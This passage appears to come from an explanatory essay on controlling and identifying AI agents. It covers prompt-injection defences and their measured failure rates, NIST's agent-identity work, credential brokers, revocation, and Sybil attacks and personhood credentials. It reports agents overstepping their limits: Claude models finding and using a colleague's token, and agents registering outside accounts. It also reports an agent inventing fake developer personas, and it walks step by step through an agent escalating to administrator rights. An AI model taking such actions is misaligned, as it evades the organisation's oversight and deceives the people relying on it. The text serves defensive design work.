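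The results depend heavily on the list of prohibited pairs. In another benchmark, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but after Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9 per cent succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4 per cent of attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded, because the agent had permission for that action. An attacker can also split the steps between two sessions, since each session starts with an empty history.

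Muruaga designed the system, wrote its rules for these tasks and ran the tests himself, so an independent evaluation would be valuable. He also compared it with Progent, an existing tool that checks individual actions and their details. Both systems stopped all the attacks in the tests they shared, and Progent's users completed slightly more of their tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that session histories are necessary, though they may be against attacks that these tests don't include.

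Alice's trip also shows a problem with prohibiting pairs. Trip-agent needs to read her calendar to learn when she is free, and then has to tell the hotel the dates. Muruaga lets a user's declared task exempt a pair from the list before the session starts, but exempting this pair would also allow the theft. Allowing an email that contains two dates while blocking one that contains the whole calendar would require a rule about the message's contents, and Muruaga leaves such checks to other tools.

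### A valid token and the wrong hotel

A valid token and an accurate log don't show that the user wanted what the agent did. Suppose trip-agent books Alice a non-refundable room an hour from her conference, and nobody has attacked it. The token is genuine, the key matches, the log records the right agent, and booking hotels is within its scope, whether or not Alice wanted that room.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1 per cent under realistic prompting. The figure is second-hand. Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers among the 39 works he reviewed addressed this problem.

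Muruaga's system does compare each action with a description of the task that the user declares in advance. In the AgentDojo tests, this cut the success rate from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for attacks that deleted things, and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for attacks that changed or created things. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's real task. In 12 of them, the attacker added a calendar event while the user's task also involved writing something, so the system could not tell the two apart. It would also be unable to tell a booking at the distant hotel from the one Alice wanted, since she had asked for a hotel booking.

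Alice could approve the particular booking instead. Muruaga's system gives each action a score based on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data are. Above a set threshold, the action needs an approval that works once and only for those exact details. A non-refundable booking should score highly for being hard to reverse. If trip-agent changed the hotel after she approved it, the approval would no longer match the booking.

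Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, applies a similar idea to purchases. One signed record contains Alice's general instruction and another contains her approval of a specific purchase, so a shop or an investigator can compare what she asked for with what she agreed to buy. For tasks she has authorized in advance, the agent can produce the second record itself if the purchase exactly meets her conditions. If those conditions covered price but not distance or refunds, trip-agent could still book the wrong hotel even though every signature was valid.

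## Who may create an identity for an agent: the NIST project

The tokens in the travel example name trip-agent and hotel-agent, but they are only useful if somebody trustworthy gave the agents those names. If trip-agent could register new agents itself, it could create hotel-agent-2 and pass its permissions to that agent, and the log would accurately record a name that no person had approved. An organisation that wants to trace logged actions to a person has to control who creates identities for agents and who can later expand their permissions.

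NIST is planning a project on how organisations should identify their agents and control what they can access. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined the project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper published in February by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The centre builds example security systems from commercially available products and publishes instructions for copying the systems.

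### What NIST proposes to demonstrate

The project would apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. Possible test cases are agents that help office staff, handle security data, or write and deploy software. For each, the NCCoE would want to show that an access system can tell agents from people, limit what each agent may do, link it to the user it works for, and log its actions under its own name. The project would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from.

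| Standard under consideration | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connect agents to tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Grant limited access through tokens |
| OpenID Connect | Pass on who logged in and what they agreed to |
| SPIFFE, with its implementation SPIRE | Issue cryptographic identities to running programs |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove identities across many systems |
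| Next Generation Access Control | Decide access from a graph of users, resources and policies |

Of these, SPIFFE and SCIM have the most to do with creating and removing identities. The others mostly work with identities that already exist.

Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a single task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They ask how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They also ask how to keep logs that an agent can't tamper with and that lead back to a human's authorisation.

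No question on the NIST project's list is directly about whether an agent may create identities for other agents, though the one about issuing keys comes closest. This gap is significant because an organisation could answer every question well and still leave an agent with permission to open accounts.

The paper is a draft and imposes no obligations. It also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, at least for the initial project. From a maintainer's point of view, that leaves out both the invented developers on GitHub and MJ Rathbun.

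### What followed the responses

The comment period closed on 2 April. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. One response, *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) from the identity software company SpruceID, proposes tying an agent's identity to hardware, software and an organisation, with a chain leading back to a responsible legal person. Shambaugh had no link to a responsible person when he tried to find MJ Rathbun's operator.

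In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on the comments to describe what organisations were doing wrong. People commonly share their passwords with agents, give them long-lived keys, or run them on a laptop under the user's own account. Fisher and Galluzzo, who wrote the post, also warn that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a vulnerability or find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. They give no figures for how often this happens, but Claude models at Anthropic did much the same when they searched for tokens.

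In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that, in the same month, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration in a DevSecOps environment, where development, security and operations teams share an automated process for releasing software. This is a demanding test because an agent that releases software often needs powerful permissions.

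On 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should decide what an agent may do separately from the agent's own decisions about what to try. It should also keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter. NIST now plans demonstrations in consumer settings as well as enterprises, and acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

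In mid-November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments, now on a rolling basis. It announced a summary of the responses and listed a draft project description as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI, according to Biometric Update.) NIST has therefore not yet tested these controls on agents in its laboratory, so for now the case for them depends on how they work.

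### A name from the system that runs the agent

Suppose a company uses an agent called release-agent to test and deploy new versions of its software. The system that issues the agent's identity should be out of the agent's reach. If release-agent can edit the list of approved identities or read the key used to sign identities, it can create any number of them.

SPIFFE, one of the standards on NIST's list, issues an identity based on what a program is and where it is running, so nobody has to give the program a password first. With SPIRE, the usual sequence is as follows:

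1. An administrator sets up a SPIRE server, which holds the key that signs the company's identities. The administrator registers an entry stating that a program on a particular machine, under a particular user account and from a particular software image, is to have the name spiffe://example.com/release-agent.
2. A helper program on that machine proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
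3. When release-agent starts, it connects to the helper through a channel that exists only inside the machine. It doesn't state a name or present a secret.
4. The helper asks the operating system which program is at the other end of the channel, and looks up its user account and software image.
5. If these match the entry, the helper gives the program a private key and a certificate. The certificate contains the registered name and the matching public key, signed by the server.
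6. When release-agent contacts another service, it presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The service checks the server's signature and reads the name.

Certificates last an hour by default, and the helper replaces each one before it expires.

Nothing release-agent writes can change the result of step 4, because the evidence comes from the operating system. To create an identity, release-agent would have to add an entry to the server. It could assume another identity by starting a program that matches that identity's entry, or by reading another program's private key from memory. The company therefore has to deny it access to the server's settings, other user accounts and other programs' memory.

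The certificate identifies a program, which may not be the same as an agent. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is*, a software vendor's blog post, says a program's identity is enough when each agent corresponds to exactly one running program, an authoritative registry lists the agents, and the identity survives restarts. The post says these conditions often fail because agents are so short-lived. If one program runs 50 short tasks for 50 employees, all 50 agents get the same certificate, and the company has recreated the shared login. The company then needs a separate identifier for each task, issued by something the agents don't control.

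The program may also stay the same while the model inside it changes. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends a short-lived identity bound to both the signed code and the model, with a new check before critical operations. An investigator could then determine which model was running, but the identity would not reveal a prompt injection, since an injection changes neither the code nor the model.

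Microsoft took a different approach with Entra Agent ID, which it released in preview in 2025. According to Microsoft's documentation, an organisation creates its agent identities from a template called a blueprint. The agent identities have no passwords or keys of their own, so the service running the agents uses the blueprint's credential to obtain tokens for each of them. Each agent identity also has a sponsor, a person responsible for it. Microsoft blocks agents from receiving some of the most powerful roles and permissions.

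The sponsor is an advantage over a bare SPIFFE name, which doesn't show who is responsible for the agent. Administrators can also set rules on a blueprint that apply to every agent made from it. But a service that holds the blueprint's credential can create agent identities, whereas under SPIRE a program can't do so unless an administrator has given it access to the server. If release-agent could read the blueprint's credential, it could create new identities and act as any existing agent from the same blueprint. The company should keep that credential on a separate machine, or at least in a separate program whose memory release-agent can't read.

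### Credentials held by a broker

Release-agent also has to use services that don't accept the company's certificates, such as an outside code host that accepts only an access token. The company can keep that token in a broker, a separate program that makes requests for the agent. To open a pull request, release-agent sends the broker a request that names the project. The broker checks the agent's certificate and the company's rules, adds the token, sends the request to the code host, and returns the result without the token.

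*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes two designs of this kind. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during a session without revealing a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standardized description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credential performs only the matching operation. SUDP gives the user more control but requires an approval for each operation.

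In its response to NIST, Project Navi LLC proposed a stricter separation for software-development agents. It would treat the agent as untrusted and put the agent, the broker and the program that carries out privileged work in separate containers. The agent's container would then hold nothing worth taking.

A broker protects only the credentials that people put in it. The Anthropic agent that opened a pull request with a colleague's token had found that token in an internal system, where a broker would not have protected it. People can also hand credentials over when an agent asks. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent request more information from its user during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use it to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but users can still enter a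 password when asked.

The broker can become a confused deputy too. It may hold tokens for many agents, and if it uses its most powerful token for every request, release-agent can do things that only another agent should be able to do. The broker needs to choose the token according to which agent is asking, much as Hardy's compiler should have written the customer's output with only the customer's authority.

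### Short lifetimes and withdrawal

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential can be used. A credential copied at a random moment stays valid for half its lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour certificate and 45 days for a 90-day key. Software that can send several requests a second can still send thousands in 30 minutes.

The certificate's lifetime does not limit how long the agent can act, because the helper keeps renewing the certificate. To stop release-agent, an administrator has to delete its entry so that renewal fails. The existing certificate may still work for up to an hour, unless the services the agent contacts check a list of withdrawn names. This delay is a reason to keep such a list for actions that can't be reversed, even when every credential is short-lived.

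If release-agent has started other agents, the administrator also has to decide what happens to them. Suppose release-agent and docs-agent have both authorised search-agent to read certain files, and search-agent has started a helper. Cancelling everything connected to release-agent would interrupt search-agent's work for docs-agent, but leaving search-agent alone would let it keep permissions from an agent the company no longer trusts.

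*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that treats these authorizations as a graph. An administrator can withdraw a single link, and a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorization remains valid. Here, search-agent could keep working for docs-agent.

That depends on docs-agent being independent. If release-agent had created docs-agent, the remaining chain of grants would lead back to release-agent, which the administrator had just shut off. A safer rule would let search-agent keep a permission only if some chain of valid grants leads from a person to that permission without passing through release-agent. The rule would also count the creation of an agent as a link in the chain. The company can apply this rule only if it has recorded who created each agent, including those that other agents created.

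### Administrator rights in two permitted steps

Release-agent sometimes needs to create a service account, which is an account for a program, so that new software can run. To save time, an administrator gives release-agent permission to create service accounts and attach roles (named bundles of permissions) to them. In this simplified system, whoever creates an account also receives a key for it.

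One day a release fails because release-agent can't change a database. It wasn't given administrator rights, but it can get them:

| Step | What release-agent does | Permission it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates an account called backup-helper and receives its key | Create service accounts |
| 2 | Attaches the administrator role to backup-helper | Attach roles |

Both steps are within its permissions, so the access system allows them. Release-agent can now log in as backup-helper and do anything an administrator can, including deleting the logs that show where backup-helper came from. If somebody notices the damage and cancels release-agent's account, backup-helper will continue to work.

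The obvious remedy is to stop the agent from creating accounts, but removing that permission alone makes the escalation shorter:

| Permission removed | Can it become an administrator? | Can it mint accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, in two steps | Yes |
| Create service accounts | Yes, in one step, by attaching the role to its own account | Only after it has become an administrator |
| Attach roles | No, if there is no other route | Yes, but they have no permissions |

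The company should therefore remove release-agent's permission to attach roles. Any account it creates will then be empty until an administrator gives the account a role. Empty accounts can still cause harm where a service counts accounts or sets limits per account, so the company should also remove the agent's permission to create accounts unless the agent needs it.

The "if" in the table matters because cloud systems often have other routes to administrator rights. Release-agent deploys software, some of which may run under an account with those rights. If release-agent can change that software's code, it can make the software use the rights on its behalf without attaching a role. An administrator who has removed one dangerous permission still needs to look for others with the same effect.

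Some companies will want agents to attach roles without a person's involvement. They can instead require that nobody may grant a permission they do not have. Let U be all the permissions that release-agent can use through any account it controls, and let G be the permissions it wants to add to a new account. If the system insists that G ⊆ U, then afterwards the agent can use

U ∪ G = U

so it has gained nothing, and the same holds after any number of grants. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, has a rule of this kind. By default, users can't write a role that contains permissions they lack, unless an administrator has specifically exempted them.

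A person could also approve each new account. They are less likely to approve carelessly than with an agent's everyday requests, such as opening files, because a company probably creates service accounts much less often. The request should include the role the account will have.

### Checking in advance whether an agent could get a right

The route in this example took only a few sentences to find, but a large company may have thousands of accounts and many rules for changing permissions. Its administrators would like a program that takes the current settings and reports whether release-agent could ever obtain administrator rights. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether such a program could work for every system.

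They represented permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or an agent, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects count as objects too, since one subject may have rights over another. Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then performs basic operations that add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not have it.

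Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no general procedure can answer this question for every system. Their proof makes the access matrix behave like a Turing machine, a model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and its rights record the symbol written there. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The commands can be set up so that a particular right appears only if the machine stops. A procedure that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any program eventually stops, which Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

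The result concerns a single procedure that would work for every possible system. It doesn't prevent an administrator from proving that a particular system is safe, or from finding the two steps in the example above.

The proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. Without creation, the question is decidable, and the argument is short. Suppose there are *s* subjects, *o* objects and *g* kinds of right. The table has *s* × *o* cells, and in each cell every right is either present or absent, so there are at most

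2^(*g* × *s* × *o*)

ways to fill it in. Destroying subjects or objects only leads to smaller tables, of which there are also finitely many. A program can start from the current table, try every command, note each new table it reaches, and repeat until no new ones appear. Since it must eventually run out of tables, it always reaches an answer.

However, the search may take far too long. With two kinds of right, three subjects and four objects, there are 2²⁴ ways to fill in the full table, or about 16.8 million, which a laptop can search. With five kinds of right, ten subjects and 50 objects, there are 2²⁵⁰⁰, too many for any computer to list. Cleverer methods can often avoid listing everything, but Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the general problem without creation is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.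 Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

They also found that the question is decidable, even with creation, if every command performs only one basic operation. The company's command for creating accounts doesn't qualify, because it creates a subject and also gives release-agent the right to use it.

The take-grant model, developed around the same time, lets subjects freely create other subjects and objects but restricts how rights can spread. If *x* has the "take" right over *y*, *x* can copy any right that *y* has. If *x* has the "grant" right over *y*, *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has. Subjects can also give up rights. Lipton and Snyder (1977) showed that a program can check whether a subject could obtain a given right, and that the time this takes is proportional to the number of accounts and links in the system.

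When everything in the system is a subject, the test is simple. A subject can obtain a right over a target if somebody already has that right and a path of take and grant links connects the two subjects. Surprisingly, the direction of the links doesn't matter, because a subject can create a new identity to get round it. Suppose a supervisor has the take right over release-agent and administrator rights over a database. The link seems to let rights flow only towards the supervisor, but the two can reverse it:

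1. Release-agent creates backup-helper, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The supervisor takes the grant right over backup-helper from release-agent.
3. The supervisor grants its database rights to backup-helper.
4. Release-agent takes those rights from backup-helper.

The supervisor has to cooperate in steps 2 and 3. The model assumes that any subject might cooperate, which is a sensible precaution if the supervisor is itself an agent that a planted instruction could mislead.

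Take-grant can be checked quickly because its rules are few and fixed, and a subject can only pass on rights that it has or can take from another. Release-agent breaks the second condition because its permission to attach any role lets it hand out rights that it doesn't have. A company that wants to be able to check its settings can either keep agents from creating accounts or let them create accounts under equally simple rules. In both cases, the check covers only the rights recorded in the company's table, so it would miss a right that release-agent gets from a token left in a readable file.

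### Where the organisation's control ends

If release-agent can reach the open internet, it may not need an account from the company. It can register with GitHub or PyPI, as the agents in the British and Anthropic tests did. The company's SPIRE server will have no record of that account, and deleting release-agent's entry on the server won't close it.

The company can send all of the agent's connections through a filter that refuses any destination not on an approved list, and run the filter where the agent can't change it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes research systems that intercept a browser's web requests or confine the programs that provide an agent's tools. These systems can control connections that a check on the agent's tool calls would miss, such as those a script opens itself.

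A list of allowed sites is a crude control over registration. If release-agent needs to download code from GitHub, the list has to include GitHub, so the agent can also reach its sign-up page. The filter could let the agent read pages but not submit forms, which would block most registrations. But then the agent couldn't open a pull request, and the broker would have to do it through an approved account. The filter would also have to decrypt the traffic to distinguish reading from submitting, which adds another place where passwords and private data could leak.

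Another possibility is to keep what the agent needs inside the company's network. AISI left its test machines connected partly because the agents had to download tools. A company can often keep copies of common software packages on its own server and let the agent install from there. The agent will sometimes need a package that isn't on the server, and the work will stop until someone adds it.

How much these limits hinder an agent depends on its job. Release-agent does similar work every week, so being restricted to a short list of sites and an internal package server might rarely get in its way. Trip-agent has to compare hotels that nobody could have listed beforehand, and would be nearly useless if it could visit only ten approved websites. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between flexibility and security, in which an agent that can use arbitrary outside information makes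 better-informed decisions but is easier to attack. NIST could help by reporting, from its planned demonstrations, how many legitimate tasks each limit prevented, along with the attacks it stopped.

Some operators will not impose any of these limits. NIST acknowledges that when agents work for consumers, the enterprises they deal with have little or no control over the agents' identities. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at ways to issue agents credentials bound to their users' identities, but this work is at an early stage. Operators could still decline to use these credentials, as they can with other agent IDs.

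## Proving that an account belongs to a person

Since some operators will not identify their agents, a website could ask its human users to prove that they are human. Reddit did not ask for such proof when researchers at the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview in November 2024. The forum has almost four million users, who post their opinions and invite others to change them. On some of the researchers' accounts, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

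### Invented life histories on Reddit

In this case, the researchers chose the deception. They set up the accounts, decided not to disclose the use of AI, and reviewed every comment. The AI models wrote the false histories but did not decide on their own to pose as people, whereas Mythos 5 did when it invented two developers on GitHub.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' preliminary write-up, describes software that randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's earlier activity. In the third, a model trained on the forum's successful comments wrote in the community's style. The software produced 16 candidate replies, a model chose the best,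 and an account posted it after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

The total number of accounts is uncertain. The moderators' notice to users, copied in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists 13 that were still active, but Reddit had already removed others. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", the symbol a user awards to a comment that has changed their view. The write-up analyses one part of this activity:

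| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but this may be an overestimate. They commented on 1,061 posts but discarded the 583 that were later deleted, and they don't say whether they also excluded human comments on deleted posts. The human baseline also includes every hasty reply, whereas the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. Even so, the AI was probably persuasive, because its personalised comments did better than about 98 per cent of the forum's most experienced persuaders. We can't tell from the experiment how much the false histories helped, because it had no condition without them.

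According to the write-up, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it. The moderators had to assure users that discussing the fake accounts under the notice would not break one of the forum's rules, so some people may have kept earlier suspicions to themselves.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. They also objected that the researchers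 had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again.

The researchers had a reason to run a live test, since a downloaded copy can't show how a real poster would respond to a new argument. That reason explains why they didn't label each comment, but not why they didn't ask the moderators for permission beforehand, which they could have done without telling the users. The moderators say they would have refused.

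The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit suspended the remaining accounts, and its top lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action.

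### Why a website can't count strangers

Other users of r/changemyview could not have known that the 13 accounts belonged to one research team. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave these attacks their name, showed that the problem is general. The paper considers computers whose only information about each other comes from messages. Each real participant should present one identity, but a dishonest one may present many. If no trusted authority vouches for the identities, a computer can either test them itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them.

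A test has to demand something that a single participant could not do twice at once. For example, a computer can send each identity a different random number *y* and ask it to find, within a time limit, values *x* and *z* such that

the last *n* bits of hash(*x* | *y* | *z*) are all zero

The only way to find them is by trial and error. Each extra bit doubles the work, but checking an answer takes almost none.

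The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer. If that computer has resources *r* and the attacker has *R*, the attacker can pass as

ρ = *R* / *r*

different participants. An attacker with 200 times the computing power can present 200 identities. The puzzles also have to go out to everyone simultaneously. Otherwise the attacker can solve one, register an identity, and then use the same computer for the next, so the number of identities has no limit.

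Having existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop an attacker from creating multiple identities. Suppose a system accepts any newcomer that three existing members vouch for. An attacker with enough resources to pass as three members can use those identities to vouch for a fourth, a fifth, and so on. Even a weak attacker can gain extra identities if the honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of ten vouchers, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 identities.

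Websites are in the worst position, because they accept new users one at a time over many years. A captcha or an email check takes some effort, but the same applicant can repeat it. The agent that spent most of its session getting a package onto PyPI could have opened a second account much faster, since it had already found an email service that PyPI accepted. Registration fees have the same weakness, because a fee that a poor but honest user can afford will not stop a well-funded attacker from paying it hundreds of times.

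Douceur's result doesn't rule out using a trusted authority, and he points out that many systems depend on one without acknowledging it. A website that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies not to give one person too many numbers. He warns that a change outside such a system can undermine it, and cheap virtual phone numbers are one example.

### A credential that shows only that its holder is a person

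*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that authorities issue credentials that would show a website that the holder is a real person, and nothing else about them. The two basic requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential and that the holder appears under a different pseudonym at each website. The pseudonyms are unlinkable, meaning that nobody can use them to connect the person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

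Suppose a government office issues credentials to passport holders, and Ana wants to join a forum that accepts them. One version of the system would work as follows:

1. Ana's phone creates a private key *k*, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key.
2. She shows the office her passport. The office checks that nobody has used that passport for a credential before, and lets her add her public key to a list of valid ones. It records that the passport has been used but not which key she added.
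3. When she joins the forum, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The phone also computes a pseudonym from her key and the forum's name, for example

   *N* = H(*k*, forum)

   where H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The proof also covers this calculation, so she can't substitute a number of her own.
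5. The forum stores *N* and opens her account.

If Ana returns with the same credential, her phone produces the same *N*. At a dating site, the second input is different, so the pseudonym is too, and the two sites can't match her pseudonyms. They might still recognise her by other means, such as her email address or browser.

Adler and colleagues argue that AI systems can't obtain personhood credentials because they can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer could also use biometrics, such as an iris scan, or ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that they have only one credential, since a person who belongs to several social circles may be able to get a credential through each.

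### One person, three accounts

Suppose Ben wants three accounts on the same forum so that two can agree with the third. If the forum allows one account per credential, his first registration succeeds. On his second attempt, his phone produces the same pseudonym, so the forum refuses to register him again. Changing his email address or internet connection doesn't help, because neither affects the pseudonym. If Ben asks the passport office for another credential, the office finds that he has already used his passport to get one.

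Ben could claim that he has lost his phone. If the office issues a new credential, his pseudonym will change and he can open a second account. To prevent this, the office has to cancel the old credential, and the forum has to stop accepting the account that goes with it. That is difficult if the office kept no record of which key was Ben's. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could instead expire quickly, so that someone who loses one waits only a short time for a replacement. The forum would then have to ask its users to prove their personhood again periodically, or accounts would stay open after the credentials used to create them had expired.

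Ben's other option is to find a second issuer. If a forum accepts *i* issuers and allows *a* accounts per credential, one person can open up to *i* × *a* accounts:

| Issuers the forum accepts | Accounts per credential | Most accounts Ben can open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |

Adler and colleagues accept this because they want people to have a choice of issuers and consider three accounts a much smaller problem than 100. That is reasonable for a forum with millions of users, where three accounts have little influence, but much less reassuring for a software project that requires two approvals. The agent on GitHub needed only two personas, so a limit of three accounts would not have stopped it. A project like that would need to accept only one issuer, or several whose rules make it hard to qualify with more than one, such as two states that each require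 residence.

A strict limit would have hindered the Zurich researchers but not stopped them. They were real people and could have obtained credentials. A single account could have posted all 1,783 comments at about 15 a day, and a personhood credential doesn't show whether its holder has worked with trauma victims. But one account that claimed all those life histories would have looked suspicious to anyone who read its past comments.

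### Credentials that people lend, sell or give to agents

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that the person is the one typing. Adler and colleagues expect that unlimited use of credentials would lead to "authentication farms", where people pass the check and hand the accounts to bots. People already earn a fraction of a cent for each captcha they solve for bots.

Their main reply is that limiting how many credentials each person can have makes them scarce. Somebody with only one credential gives up more by selling it, so buyers have to pay more. Regular checks that the original holder still has the credential would also shorten the time that a stolen or purchased one is useful. And if someone does give a dating account to an agent for a scam, the agent has one profile instead of the hundreds it might otherwise have had.

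The argument about scarcity is weaker if people sell accounts and keep their credentials. Ben has a different pseudonym on every site, so he can open an account on a forum he never uses, sell it, and lose only the chance to join that forum. If the buyer misbehaves, the forum can ban Ben's pseudonym, but no other site will know. An authority could punish sellers more severely only if it could trace accounts to their owners, which the privacy protection is meant to prevent.

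An agent may not need to buy a credential if its user already has one. If Ana's agent can operate her phone or read her private key, it can open accounts that the forum will count as hers. The key should therefore be in hardware that the agent can't read, and using it should require Ana's fingerprint. Even then, she could approve the registration and let the agent do everything afterwards. Adler and colleagues concede that a site may find this hard to detect, and suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours. Scott Shambaugh found that pattern in MJ Rathbun's record, although a more careful operator could have run the agent only during office hours.

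Ana may also want to disclose that she uses an agent. Adler and colleagues propose letting the agent show that it acts for a real person, without revealing who. If the agent caused trouble, the site could suspend Ana's ability to verify agents. A marketplace could also detect that several bidders belonged to one person, who might be using them to fake demand for an item. A credential like this could have let GitHub bar MJ Rathbun's operator from verifying another agent there, but Shambaugh still wouldn't have learned who the operator was.

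Adler and colleagues also expect honest operators to verify their agents voluntarily, which would make unverified agents look suspicious. But a lack of verification is suspicious only if honest people can easily get credentials, and many can't.

### People without documents and issuers with power

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. If important websites required a credential based on a passport, they would exclude these people, even though they are real people the system is supposed to recognise. The proposed remedies are to keep credentials optional for basic services and to have issuers that accept other evidence. Nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint, so biometric issuers could reach people without papers, but they have to process very sensitive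 data and may make more errors for some groups than for others.

The issuer also gains new power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, making it easier to dismiss their posts as the work of bots. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and websites would have trouble noticing because each proof hides which credential was used. Websites gain power too, because banned users find it much harder to return, even if they broke a rule by accident.

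Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, published software, democratic oversight, and several competing issuers. Competition helps people who have been refused by one issuer, but each additional issuer that a website accepts also lets a dishonest user open more accounts. They acknowledge that this tradeoff has no perfect solution. I don't expect cryptography to provide one, because the disagreement is about how much deception a site should tolerate to keep access open.

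There is little evidence from real use. World ID, which scans people's irises and was then called Worldcoin, announced six million sign-ups in July 2024, and British Columbia's government already issued a similar credential. A count of sign-ups doesn't show whether a system reduces deception or how many holders have sold their accounts. Several of the proposal's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded the company behind World ID. The paper discloses this connection and states that it doesn't endorse any particular system.

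### Legal duties to disclose an AI

Lawmakers have mostly taken the opposite approach and placed duties on those who make or use AI systems. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own names. They must design systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use a system, have narrower duties, such as labelling deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

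In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues wrote that Article 50 of the EU AI Act would take effect in August 2026. The EU then amended the act in July. The European Commission's original proposal for the amendments would have given providers of existing systems longer to add machine-readable marks to generated content, but it would not have postponed the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Companies should check the amended text for the final dates.

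California's bot-disclosure law, in force since 2019, applies to the person who uses a bot and places no duty on the platforms where bots operate. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

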